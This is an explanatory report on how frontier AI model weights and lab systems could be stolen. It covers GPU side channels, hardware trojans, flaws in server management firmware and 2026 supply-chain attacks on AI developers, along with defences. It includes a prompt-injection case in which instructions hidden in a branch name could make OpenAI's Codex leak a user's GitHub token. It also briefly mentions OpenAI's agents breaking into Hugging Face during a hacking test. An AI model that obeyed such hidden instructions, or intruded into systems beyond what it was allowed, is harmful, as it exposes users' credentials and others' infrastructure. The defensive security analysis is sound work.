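In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a very small, two-layer network by placing a probe almost directly on the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA computer for robots and other small devices. By combining several signals from each recording, they could find a weight with about 10,000 recordings, whereas an earlier peer-reviewed attack by some of the same researchers had needed millions. They also had to choose the network's inputs carefully, which an outsider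 usually can't do with a language model.

They then placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in each of three groups and was looking for the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one group, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. So the signal carries information about the weights, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting it from this distance is not yet practical. Extracting a whole model remains difficult even with the probe on the chip.

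The connection between a GPU and the rest of its computer leaks the most information. *Hermes Attack*, a paper presented at a peer-reviewed security conference in 2021 and cited by Smith and Ingram, showed that someone with physical access could record the unencrypted traffic on this connection and recover entire models from it. Encrypting the connection would stop a simple recording device, though a skilled attacker with physical access might also target the encryption.

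None of these weight-recovery experiments used a current data-centre GPU running a frontier model. The lack of such a demonstration is only weak evidence that these GPUs are safe, because IAPS considers today's AI hardware poorly defended against side channels and notes that secret designs make the hardware hard for independent researchers to study.

### Why a slow leak is enough for a key

The table gives transfer times for a one-terabyte model (a trillion parameters of one byte each), a compressed copy a tenth of that size, and a 256-bit encryption key.

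| Rate | Whole model | Compressed copy | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a second | 250,000 years | 25,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years | 25 years | A quarter of a second |
| 25 kilobits a second (the Sorbonne trojan) | 10 years | 1 year | A hundredth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days | Almost instant |
| 1 gigabit a second | A little over 2 hours | 13 minutes | Almost instant |

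Even at one bit a second, an encryption key can leak in a few minutes, but it is useful only if the attacker can also get the encrypted data. For example, a spy might tap the fibre between two data centres, record encrypted weights as the lab copies them from one site to the other, and wait for an implant to send the key. The slow channel then has to carry only the key, because the spy gets the weights from the lab's own fast connection. Harris and Harris report that former cyber operators consider even private fibre links between sites highly vulnerable to states, although the details are not public.

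Harris and Harris nevertheless think some hostile states can plausibly steal weights directly through side channels, because they believe that secret techniques in TEMPEST, the practice of spying on equipment through its stray emissions, may be far ahead of what most people assume. To copy the whole model in a year, such a state would have to collect about 250 kilobits per second without interruption, or 25 kilobits per second for the compressed copy.

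The Sorbonne trojan reached the lower of those rates, so they are not physically absurd. But that trojan was a transmitter built to send data, whereas Horvath and colleagues needed two million recordings to narrow down single weights from ordinary emissions. Stealing a model directly through such emissions alone would therefore require a very large advance over public research. A planted transmitter is the more believable threat, and several might be able to share the task. If each of the 72 GPUs in a rack held an equal share of the model and could leak it at the Sorbonne rate, together they would leak the whole model in 52 days.

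### From a small wireless device to a data centre

A trojan of a few hundred logic elements would be a far smaller fraction of a large data-centre GPU than of a Wi-Fi transmitter, so it should be even harder to spot in photographs or power measurements. It would also be harder to design. In the Sorbonne scenario, one chip contains the whole model, the memory and the radio, whereas a frontier model is spread over many GPUs and its weights move between several kinds of memory as the system runs.

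A data-centre GPU also has no Wi-Fi transmitter, so the trojan would need another way to send data out, such as a compromised network card or a pattern in the server's power use. Data hidden in a preamble is lost at the first switch or access point, which generates a new preamble when it forwards the message. The attacker would therefore need a receiver on the same link or close to the server.

Shielding makes radio leaks much slower. According to Horvath and colleagues, a metal enclosure would fix the leak they measured from a metre away. Harris and Harris recommend shielded rooms, fibre instead of copper cables, and a minimum distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment. They doubt that existing sites can be upgraded. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* explores what operators could add to an existing data centre to protect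 it, even against a state that hides equipment inside the servers.

Shielding does much less for keys than for weights. The highest rate at which any channel can carry data reliably is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is its bandwidth and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Take a radio leak with a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal one-hundredth as strong as the noise. It could carry at most 14 kilobits a second, enough to send the whole model in 18 years. A shield that made the signal a thousand times weaker would cut the rate to about 14 bits a second. The model would then take almost 18,000 years, but a key would still take only 18 seconds. Labs should therefore also change their keys often, so that each stolen key opens less data.

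Network monitoring, unlike shielding, can catch a large transfer over the lab's cables, but it misses data that leaves by other routes. MIRI points out that an attacker might smuggle data past a monitor even if it covered every fibre leaving a cluster. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design for sites that only run finished models. It splits the system into isolated parts and connects some of them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND says that operators could build such a site with existing technology, but that its fixed software and limited connections would make it unsuitable for general use. A research lab that changes its code every day could hardly work under those restrictions.

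The experiments differ most from a real operation against a lab in the attacker's access to the design. Both 2025 teams assumed a dishonest designer or manufacturer who could place the trojan exactly where it was needed. A spy at the plant that makes NVIDIA's chips would have to understand an extremely complex layout, change it without causing faults, and get the change through production unnoticed. Harris and Harris mention that it would be easier to hack into the right network and modify the firmware that goes onto finished chips. The attacker would not have to alter the circuits and could prepare the change long after the design is complete.

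## Flaws found in the controllers that manage AI servers

An attacker may not need a spy at a supplier to change a server's firmware, because the firmware often contains flaws that let outsiders in. Researchers have found many such flaws in the baseboard management controller (BMC). Gladstone redacted its account of what an attacker could do with a BMC, but published research now describes much of what is possible.

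### A second computer inside the server

In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026), a co-founder of the security firm runZero, describes the BMC as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash storage, user accounts and copy of Linux. The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts when someone plugs the server in and keeps running after the server shuts down, until someone disconnects the mains supply.

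An administrator with a BMC login can remotely do most of what a technician at the machine could, including watching the screen, typing commands, cutting the power, starting the server from a virtual disk and replacing firmware. Some BMCs can also read the main processor's memory directly. In 2019, researchers used an HPE BMC to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. The BMC copied the memory over the server's internal wiring, without running any program on the main processor.

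Security software can't detect an intruder in the baseboard management controller (BMC) because the software runs on the server's main processor and the BMC is a separate chip. The intruder can survive a reinstall of the operating system. It can also survive a BMC firmware update, because the compromised BMC carries out the update and reports the result. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE's BMCs in 2021, faked the firmware update and stayed in place.

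While a model runs, its weights sit mostly in the GPUs' memory, so a thief usually couldn't get them by reading the main processor's memory. The thief would more likely use the baseboard management controller (BMC) to take over the server's operating system and copy the weights from there.

An attacker can also move from a server to its BMC. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 paper, showed that someone with full control of a server's operating system could usually take over its BMC without a password, even if the BMC was fully patched. That would give the attacker access to the management network that links the BMCs, where they could look for another vulnerable BMC and use it to take over its server. According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), thousands of servers in a GPU cloud may share such a network.

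### How one supplier's code reaches many brands

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware instead of writing it. The American company AMI sells a widely used package called MegaRAC, which each maker adapts to its own machines. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* names Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the companies whose devices include AMI's BMC products. A flaw in AMI's code can therefore appear in servers from competing companies in several countries.

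A repair has to follow the same path. AMI sends a patch to the server makers, each of which must build it into its own firmware and publish an update. The operator then has to take machines out of service to install it. A reseller may also stand between the server maker and the operator. When Supermicro announced a BMC flaw in July 2026, the reseller Thomas-Krenn used *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) to tell its customers where to find updates for its own products.

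Cloudflare, which runs data centres around the world, has described how it dealt with a serious weakness affecting two older BMC chips from ASPEED, the dominant maker of such chips. The weakness let software on a server read and change the BMC's memory. Cloudflare had to ask the server's manufacturer, Quanta, whether its firmware blocked this, and found that only some versions did. It then tested a patch and installed it on the affected machines.

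Buying new servers doesn't avoid the delay. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* warns that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, so a new server can have a flaw that its maker fixed months earlier.

### CVE-2024-54085

Eclypsium found this flaw in MegaRAC while following up a similar one it had reported in 2023. AMI's earlier patch had worked, but a new way around the login had appeared. Eclypsium could not tell whether the patch was incomplete or a change elsewhere in the code had caused the problem. The firmware could mistake a forged network request for one from the server itself and let the sender in without a password.

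The intruder could then create an administrator account, install malware or altered firmware, and possibly damage the hardware by raising its voltage. Eclypsium also warned that an attacker might make every BMC on the same part of the management network restart its server repeatedly, and that operators would have no way to stop the restarts.

AMI released its patch on 11 March 2025. MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the flaw's official record, rates its severity at 10, the maximum. Eclypsium lowered the score to between 9.4 and 9.6 for a BMC that an attacker can reach only from a neighbouring network.

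Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in HPE's Cray XD670 and Asus's RS720A-E11-RS24U, and found it in an ASRock Rack device by reading the code without running it. SecurityWeek also lists Lenovo as a confirmed brand. HPE and Lenovo released updates that month, according to The Hacker News. Eclypsium also found about 1,000 possibly vulnerable BMCs on the public internet, a count that excludes machines behind company firewalls.

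Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published its findings. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation". Federal civilian agencies must fix anything in the catalogue by a set date. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* called the flaw the first in a BMC to be added to the catalogue, and Moore agrees.

No public information identifies who exploited the flaw or whom they attacked. CISA named no attacker or victim in its notice, and the official record still listed neither after its last update in February 2026. Halcyon's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Flaws in AMI, D-Link, and Fortinet Devices* also described the scale of the attacks as unknown. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, reasonably predicted that AI data centres would attract state hackers, but its prediction doesn't connect this flaw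 to any state or AI company.

Attackers had targeted BMCs before the 2025 catalogue entry. Moore lists a 2017 HPE flaw that attackers exploited widely and the 2018 JungleSec ransomware campaign. The iLOBleed malware could wipe a server's disks on command. These cases are good evidence that criminals and saboteurs find BMCs useful, though none involved stealing an AI model.

### What NVIDIA's own team found

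NVIDIA has a team that attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before others do. While testing an NVIDIA machine, the team found several ways to break into the machine's AMI firmware from the network, according to the listing for its 2023 DEF CON talk, *Breaking BMC*. The team had no source code, so it worked backwards from a copy of the firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits.

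Several of the flaws exposed login details. Small differences in the BMC's response time revealed which user names existed, and the firmware stored its encrypted passwords beside the keys needed to decrypt them. Other flaws were functions that gave logged-in users far too much power. One undocumented function could read and change the memory of the program that handles management commands, though NVIDIA doesn't suggest that anyone planted it as a backdoor.

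Attackers could exploit another flaw without logging in. The firmware copied data from a login attempt into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could overwrite nearby memory and run code. The BMC firmware lacked the standard protections that make this kind of attack much harder on modern operating systems.

The team then used the BMC to change the server's start-up settings and reach the operating system without a user's password. It also confirmed that the BMC could turn off Secure Boot, which is meant to stop a server from starting with unapproved software.

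NVIDIA advises operators to isolate their BMCs, install updates quickly and watch for changes in firmware, settings and logins. They should also ask suppliers how they build and test the firmware, and require the missing memory protections. AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA published its own notices alongside AMI's so that its customers wouldn't have to wait for AMI's usual process.

The study is especially credible because NVIDIA was reporting problems in equipment it sells. But it is three years old, and an operator with current firmware should have the fixes. The flaws researchers reported in 2026 are better evidence of how much the industry has learned.

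### The flaws of 2026

| Published | Firmware | What an attacker could do | Login needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Supermicro | Install altered firmware that passes the signature check | Yes, as administrator |
| June | Supermicro | Run commands on the BMC, possibly gaining lasting control of it | Yes, as administrator |
| July | Supermicro | Run code on the BMC | Yes |
| August | Several brands, including Supermicro, and the shared OpenBMC code | Become administrator, in the worst cases | No, in the worst cases |

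The January flaws came at the end of a long series of repairs. Supermicro's BMCs check a digital signature before they accept new firmware, and in January 2025 the company disclosed a way around the check. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Binarly defeated the repair and then the next one. Each firmware file contains a table of the parts that the signature covers. The researchers moved genuine code elsewhere in the file, changed the table so that the BMC checked it there, and ran their own code from the usual place.

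The third set of patches blocked this attack, more than a year after the first disclosure. Ivanov noted that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. On one of the two boards he examined, the new checks also ran in a less protected part of the system, where an intruder with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

The red team at CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, found the June flaw. Supermicro was not aware of any malicious use of it. It is encouraging that a GPU cloud company looks for such flaws itself, but an ordinary tenant can't easily do the same.

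A study of weak passwords also appeared in July. Experts have known since 2013 about a flaw in IPMI 2.0, a management standard. The standard requires a BMC to send a code derived from an account's password before the other side has proved who it is. An attacker can save the code and test guesses on his own computers, where the BMC can't detect or block failed attempts.

Researchers at the security firm Lava found 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) reachable from the internet, most of them made by Supermicro, and 24,650 gave out a password hash before login. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that two of the BMCs belonged to an American company that rents out GPU servers. The company's rules allowed testing, and the researchers recovered both passwords. They stopped there and told the company, which closed the gap.

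Both passwords had Supermicro's factory format of ten capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all of the roughly 141 trillion possibilities in about an hour. Trying every 16-letter password at the same speed would take about 35,000 years. Supermicro said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware and repeated its advice to change the factory password during installation.

In August, Moore presented 123 confirmed flaws, nine of them critical. Most require a login, but four sequences of flaws in three makers' firmware let an attacker become an administrator without one. The affected firmware included OpenBMC, an open-source project whose code is used in Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField cards and machines at Google, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. A mistake in OpenBMC's login process can therefore spread as widely as one at AMI. todb's *Lights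 Out* (2026), a runZero post, formally disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) says the company will release technical details of individual flaws as its disclosure agreements with suppliers end.

Moore's scans also covered about 130,000 devices on companies' internal networks. Attackers could have taken over about 8% of them without a password before his discoveries, and 29% afterwards. Network World gives higher figures from his talk, 12% and about a third. The devices belonged to runZero's customers, so the sample may not represent AI companies.

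### From a flaw to a foreign operation

These flaws let a foreign attacker skip some of the hardest steps of tampering with a part. The customer has already bought the flawed product, installed it and probably inspected it. The attacker needs only a way to reach the BMC over a network or from the server's operating system.

Finding such flaws is also becoming easier. Moore used AI models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 suppliers, and most of the work took about a month. An intelligence service could do the same and keep the results secret. This makes Gladstone's belief that hostile states know of undisclosed flaws in the labs' systems more plausible, but doesn't confirm it.

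There is much less evidence that any state planted the flaws. AMI, Supermicro and HPE have all made similar mistakes for years, which carelessness explains well. Network World reports that Supermicro built a fixed password into its firmware to stop BMCs from leaking users' passwords, and that attackers could use the fixed password to get in. Someone who found it without knowing its history might reasonably have called it a backdoor. A skilled spy would try to make a planted flaw look like a mistake, so the code alone can't show whether a flaw was deliberate. The disputed reports of spy chips on Supermicro's boards are a separate matter, because these flaws are in firmware.

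No public evidence shows that anyone has used a BMC flaw against a frontier lab. The two passwords at the GPU company show that real AI equipment can be badly protected, but not that an intruder got there before the researchers.

A BMC regularly requests descriptions from the server's network cards, power supplies and GPUs, but it doesn't verify that the replies come from genuine parts. Moore therefore lists a counterfeit or second-hand component as a possible source of attack. Even a tampered power supply with no access to weights might send a reply that exploits a bug in how the BMC reads it, allowing an attacker to take over the server through the BMC.

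### Defences and their limits

The usual first step is to put BMCs on a separate management network that outsiders can't reach. Cloudflare's staff must connect through intermediate machines that check their identity. The company also limits the commands a server can send to its own BMC, disables factory accounts and logs all BMC activity. When it learned of the weakness in its ASPEED chips, these logs helped it check for malicious activity, and it detected none.

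A separate management network provides less isolation if some servers use one port for both ordinary and management traffic. On those servers, a BMC that loses its settings may give itself an address on whatever network the port is connected to, and Moore thinks this explains many of the BMCs exposed on the internet. Servers with a dedicated management port avoid the problem. Operators should also turn off the channel that lets a server command its BMC without a password, as some companies that rent out whole servers already do. Otherwise, an intruder on one server can use that channel to reach the management network.

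Dividing the management network into small groups also helps. If an operator splits 10,000 servers into groups of 100, an intruder in one BMC can directly reach 99 others instead of 9,999. A lab would still have to protect the systems that administrators use to manage all the groups.

Signature checks should stop an attacker from installing altered firmware, but Supermicro's long effort to repair its check shows that they can fail. Supermicro prints the factory password on a label on the server, so in principle a warehouse worker could have used it with one of the January flaws to install altered firmware before the customer received the machine. Signatures also don't help when the maker's genuine firmware contains the flaw, as AMI's did, or when a spy at the supplier can get malicious code signed. Attestation has a similar limit, since it would correctly report that a server was running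 AMI's genuine but vulnerable release.

Open-source firmware could shorten the wait for fixes. Cloudflare chose OpenBMC partly so that it could build its own firmware and fix urgent flaws faster. Outsiders can also inspect the code, although critical flaws remained in it until 2026. An operator that builds its own firmware must also test it, which may be too much for a small data centre.

Harris and Harris would go further and replace existing BMCs with a simpler design that outsiders can audit. Rapid7 (2013) noted that suppliers already sold removable BMCs as plug-in modules and cards. A module would let an operator change a suspect BMC without discarding an expensive server. But the replacement would still need to control the server's power, start-up process and firmware, so a flaw in it could be just as serious. If every lab bought the same module, they would all share its flaws. A dishonest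 technician could also swap the BMC more easily if replacing it took only a few minutes.

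## Software dependencies: what recorded attacks show

A lab's software can change several times a day as automated systems fetch outside code and build it into the lab's own programs, whereas a server's firmware may stay the same for months. Criminals and state-linked hackers have both used this outside code to carry out attacks. In 2026 some of their attacks reached OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, and both companies published accounts.

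A lab can choose its software dependencies carefully, but those usually have dependencies of their own, which outsiders choose. In March 2026, an attacker added a package called plain-crypto-js as a dependency of axios, a popular library that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Everyone who installed the new version of axios also got plain-crypto-js, including OpenAI, whose engineers had no reason to know that the package existed.

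### Where an attacker can interfere

Installers download most open-source packages from public stores called registries, the largest of which are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package's maintainer, the person or team who looks after it, publishes new versions there. An attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can also publish new versions, and installers will accept them as genuine. An attacker can also upload a package whose name causes installers to mistake it for another, as someone did to PyTorch in 2022.

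Larger projects leave publishing to a build system, which automatically tests, packages and uploads the code. The system needs credentials for this, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that give access to other systems. Someone who can run code on the build system may be able to publish an altered package without changing the source code that other developers read.

A downloaded AI model can also carry an attack. Files in pickle, a Python format that many developers have used to store models, can contain commands that the computer runs while loading them. A newer format called safetensors stores only the model's weights and a description of them. This removes the danger, but developers still can't tell from the format whether someone has altered the weights.

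Coding assistants read outside text and can run commands, so they give attackers another way to gain access. VentureBeat (2026) describes a flaw that the security firm BeyondTrust found in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Codex did not check the name of a code branch, a parallel version of a project, before copying it into a command. An attacker could hide instructions in the name to obtain the user's access token for GitHub, where many developers store their code. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by February 2026.

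### From an altered package to internal systems

The attacks of 2026 mostly followed one sequence:

1. The attacker publishes an altered version of a popular package.
2. Laptops and build systems that always fetch the latest version install it within minutes.
3. The altered code runs during installation or when a program first uses the package, and searches the machine for credentials.
4. It sends them to a server that the attacker controls.
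5. The attacker uses them to enter private code stores and cloud accounts, or to alter another package.

Credentials take up a few kilobytes, so the attacker doesn't have to move terabytes out unnoticed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the sequence as a cycle that continues as long as it yields new credentials.

One campaign repeated this cycle several times in nine days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* dates the attack on Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, to 19 March and the attack on the security company Checkmarx to 23 March. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign then reached two Python packages, LiteLLM on 24 March and the telephone library Telnyx on 27 March.

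### SolarWinds, PyTorch and XZ Utils

The best-known state operation of this kind began on the build system of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program helps organisations manage their networks. Malicious software on that system replaced a source file with an altered version when SolarWinds compiled Orion. SolarWinds signed the altered program and distributed it as a normal update from March 2020. About 18,000 customers received it, but the attackers followed up at only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020, and the US government later attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

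The SVR sent its code to everyone and then chose whom to spy on, so it did not have to get a tampered product to the right customer. An intelligence service could do the same with a library that both frontier labs and thousands of other companies use.

The fake torchtriton package of 2022 was a cruder attack. It affected Linux users who installed PyTorch between 25 and 30 December using the nightly build, an experimental version published daily. The ordinary releases were safe. Someone who claimed responsibility said he was a security researcher and had deleted the data, but outsiders could not verify either claim. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI with a dummy package. They also asked PyPI to give them the old name and delete the malicious version.

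Someone using the name Jia Tan spent over two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, until the project's overworked maintainer handed over control of releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many machines through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the backdoor about five weeks after its release, before most Linux distributions had put the new version into their stable editions. Many experts suspect a state was responsible because the operation required so much patience, but nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

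### LiteLLM and the breach at Mercor

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface, and users install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Its build system ran Trivy to check the code for security problems, and the attack on Trivy exposed the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On 24 March 2026, the attackers used the token to publish two versions of LiteLLM containing a credential stealer. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a Mozilla.ai blog post, lists cloud credentials, API keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets among the data the malware took.

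Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI, which runs the registry and has its records, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. There may have been fewer victims than downloads, because an automated system can download the same package many times.

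The most serious reported consequence for AI developers was a data theft from Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. VentureBeat reports that attackers took four terabytes, including material about Meta's training methods, and that Meta suspended its partnership with Mercor indefinitely. It doesn't say who measured the four terabytes or how much of the material was sensitive. But if the account is right, the attackers obtained some of Meta's research knowledge without entering Meta's own systems.

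Google tracks the attackers as UNC6780, better known as TeamPCP, and says they used the stolen credentials for extortion. The chain from Trivy to LiteLLM is good evidence that one group carried out both attacks. No source here links the group to a government.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the attack, with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published another malicious version. LiteLLM (2026) says this version stole credentials and could load tools for controlling a machine remotely. The company withdrew it the same day and did not name a culprit.

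### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

In the axios attack, the attacker changed the email address on a maintainer's account and used the account to publish two versions of the library that included the package plain-crypto-js. Installing either version automatically started a program that fetched a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux and then tried to erase its traces. The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, and the attack lasted just under three hours.

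In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google (2026) attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea that mainly seeks money. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, with the same unusual identifying text in its messages and the same hiding places on disk. Someone had also connected to the attacker's server through a VPN machine that UNC1069 had used before. A different attacker could imitate the code or rent the same VPN service, but the two findings together make a fairly strong case. Outsiders can compare the two backdoors themselves but have to trust Google about the connection records.

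OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that one of its automated processes downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The process signed OpenAI's macOS apps, including ChatGPT, and had access to the signing certificate, which an attacker could have used to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of events that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no sign that anyone had entered its other systems or taken intellectual property.

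No public evidence suggests that the attackers were targeting OpenAI. Users normally download that line of axios over 100 million times a week, so a group seeking money would have had plenty of other victims. Even so, a state-linked group ran its code inside a frontier lab's release process, and the lab has confirmed it.

### The TanStack worm

TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

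The attacker published malicious TanStack packages without needing a maintainer's password. TanStack's build system ran code from changes that outsiders proposed, and the attacker used this to plant altered files in a cache that the release process also used. The malicious code then took a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker never modified the publishing instructions. The packages therefore came with a valid cryptographic record that correctly identified TanStack's official build system as their source.

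The malicious code was a worm that spread by itself, using the credentials it found to infect more packages. It also copied the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain keys to other services. The security firm StepSecurity detected the attack within 20 minutes.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the worm reached two employees' devices. From there it accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and stole what OpenAI calls limited credential material. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace certificates for the second time in two months. OpenAI investigated with an outside forensics firm and found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no theft of other code.

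In 2026, the worm infected a Mistral developer's device and published altered versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. The JavaScript versions didn't work because a file was missing, but the Python version stole credentials from Linux machines. Each set was available for about three hours. Mistral reported no effect on its own infrastructure.

Wiz, a cloud security firm, attributed the attack to TeamPCP with high confidence. Grafana Labs, a software company the worm also reached, describes its case as a ransom incident, which fits a criminal motive.

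These disclosures are valuable because the companies confirmed embarrassing facts. But the companies also had reasons to play down the damage, and neither published the full forensic evidence. Source code is much easier to steal than weights, so OpenAI could have lost far more than credentials when the worm accessed its repositories.

### Testing the Gladstone witness's claim

The table groups the cases by who was responsible, as far as anyone has established.

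| Culprit | Case | Way in | Duration | Known effect on AI companies | Evidence about the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | SolarWinds, 2020 | Build system | About nine months | No known theft from a frontier lab | US government named Russia's SVR |
| State-linked group seeking money | axios, March 2026 | Maintainer's account | Three hours | Ran in OpenAI's app-signing process; certificate probably not taken | Reused malware and a VPN machine |
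| Criminals | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | Two and a half hours | Reported theft of four terabytes from Mercor | Links to TeamPCP's other attacks; extortion |
| Criminals | TanStack, May 2026 | Build system | Six minutes of publishing, detected within 20 | Credentials taken from OpenAI; altered Mistral packages | Wiz named TeamPCP with high confidence |
| Unknown | PyTorch, 2022 | Fake package in the registry | Five days | Files and settings taken from people who installed it | An unverified claim of responsibility |
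| Unknown | XZ Utils, 2024 | Trusted maintainer | Five weeks | None known | A false name and much patience |
| Unknown | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Build system | Less than a day | No victim named | None published |

A specialist told Harris and Harris, no later than April 2025, that foreign services or accidents had compromised libraries used by leading labs. Of the cases in the table, only the PyTorch compromise had clearly affected such a library by then. It was neither an accident nor a proven intelligence operation. The specialist may have known of other cases that never became public.

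In 2026, attackers twice compromised libraries that OpenAI used, within two months, and OpenAI has acknowledged both cases. The evidence that foreign intelligence services use this route is much weaker. UNC1069 has links to North Korea, which is known to use hackers to raise money, so a financial motive doesn't rule out government direction. But no public evidence shows an intelligence service using a library to steal a frontier lab's research or weights.

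Harris and Harris also cite Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read customers' data on its cloud servers. The case is good evidence of Chinese interest in the access that software suppliers have to customers' data, though it involved no AI library.

Labs can also expose their own code by accident, with no outside library involved. In the clearest recent example, Anthropic published a version of its assistant Claude Code on 31 March 2026 with a file that led to 513,000 lines of the product's source code. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and that it was the second such leak in 13 months. Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, could have downloaded the code.

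The record probably also over-represents thieves who want quick results. A worm that steals every password it can find soon attracts attention, whereas the SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for months. If a state altered a library so that the malicious code ran only inside one lab, the attack might never appear in a table like this one.

### Components that many developers share

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives programs inside a container access to the machine's GPUs. Many cloud providers use it to let several customers share equipment, and containers should stop each customer's programs from reaching those of other customers. In September 2024, Wiz disclosed a flaw that let a malicious container escape and take control of the host machine. Researchers later found that NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a second serious flaw, which an attacker could exploit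 with a three-line container file. A privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the customer's container, and those settings could make it load the customer's code.

An attacker who escaped this way could have read other customers' data and models on the same machine. As with AMI's BMC firmware, one supplier's mistake affected many competing services. There is no sign that anyone planted these vulnerabilities, and Wiz did not report any attacks that used them. A lab that rents whole machines faces less risk from other customers, but it would still have been exposed if an employee had run a malicious container from an outside source.

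During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site from which many developers download models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The case shows that a supplier to much of the industry was vulnerable to intrusion, but no foreign state was involved.

### Which defences would have worked

A developer can *pin* a dependency by naming the exact version to install. A lock file pins every package, including indirect dependencies, and records each one's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned and fetched the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container were not affected because it used pinned packages, according to a company notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Pinning would also have protected OpenAI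 from the malicious axios version, and a checksum of the genuine torchtriton would have exposed the fake. But pinning would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because customers chose to install the update and would have pinned the altered version.

A *release delay* makes installers ignore any package younger than, for example, three days. It would have blocked the LiteLLM, axios and TanStack attacks, because defenders caught all three within hours. OpenAI began introducing delays after the axios attack, but the two devices that the worm reached in May had not yet received the new settings. A three-day delay would still have left users exposed to the fake torchtriton for about two of the five days, and it would have made almost no difference to the SolarWinds or XZ Utils attacks. Delays also hold back urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends scanning for known flaws and letting urgent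 fixes through early.

With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets exactly the same file. A second party can then rebuild a package and compare it with the published one. This is the best software defence against an attack like SolarWinds, where the altered code entered during compilation. It would also have flagged the LiteLLM package in March, which didn't match the public source. Part of the XZ backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so comparing the two could have revealed it. However, someone has to make the comparison before the package is used, and it can't detect malicious code that is already in the source.

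A *component list*, often called a software bill of materials, records every package and version in a program. It would not have stopped any of these attacks, but it makes affected software faster to find afterwards. A lab with complete lists could have searched them for plain-crypto-js within minutes of Google's warning. A list can also show that a company was not exposed. When the worm altered Mistral's Python package, LiteLLM could tell customers that its software connects to Mistral directly and never uses that package.

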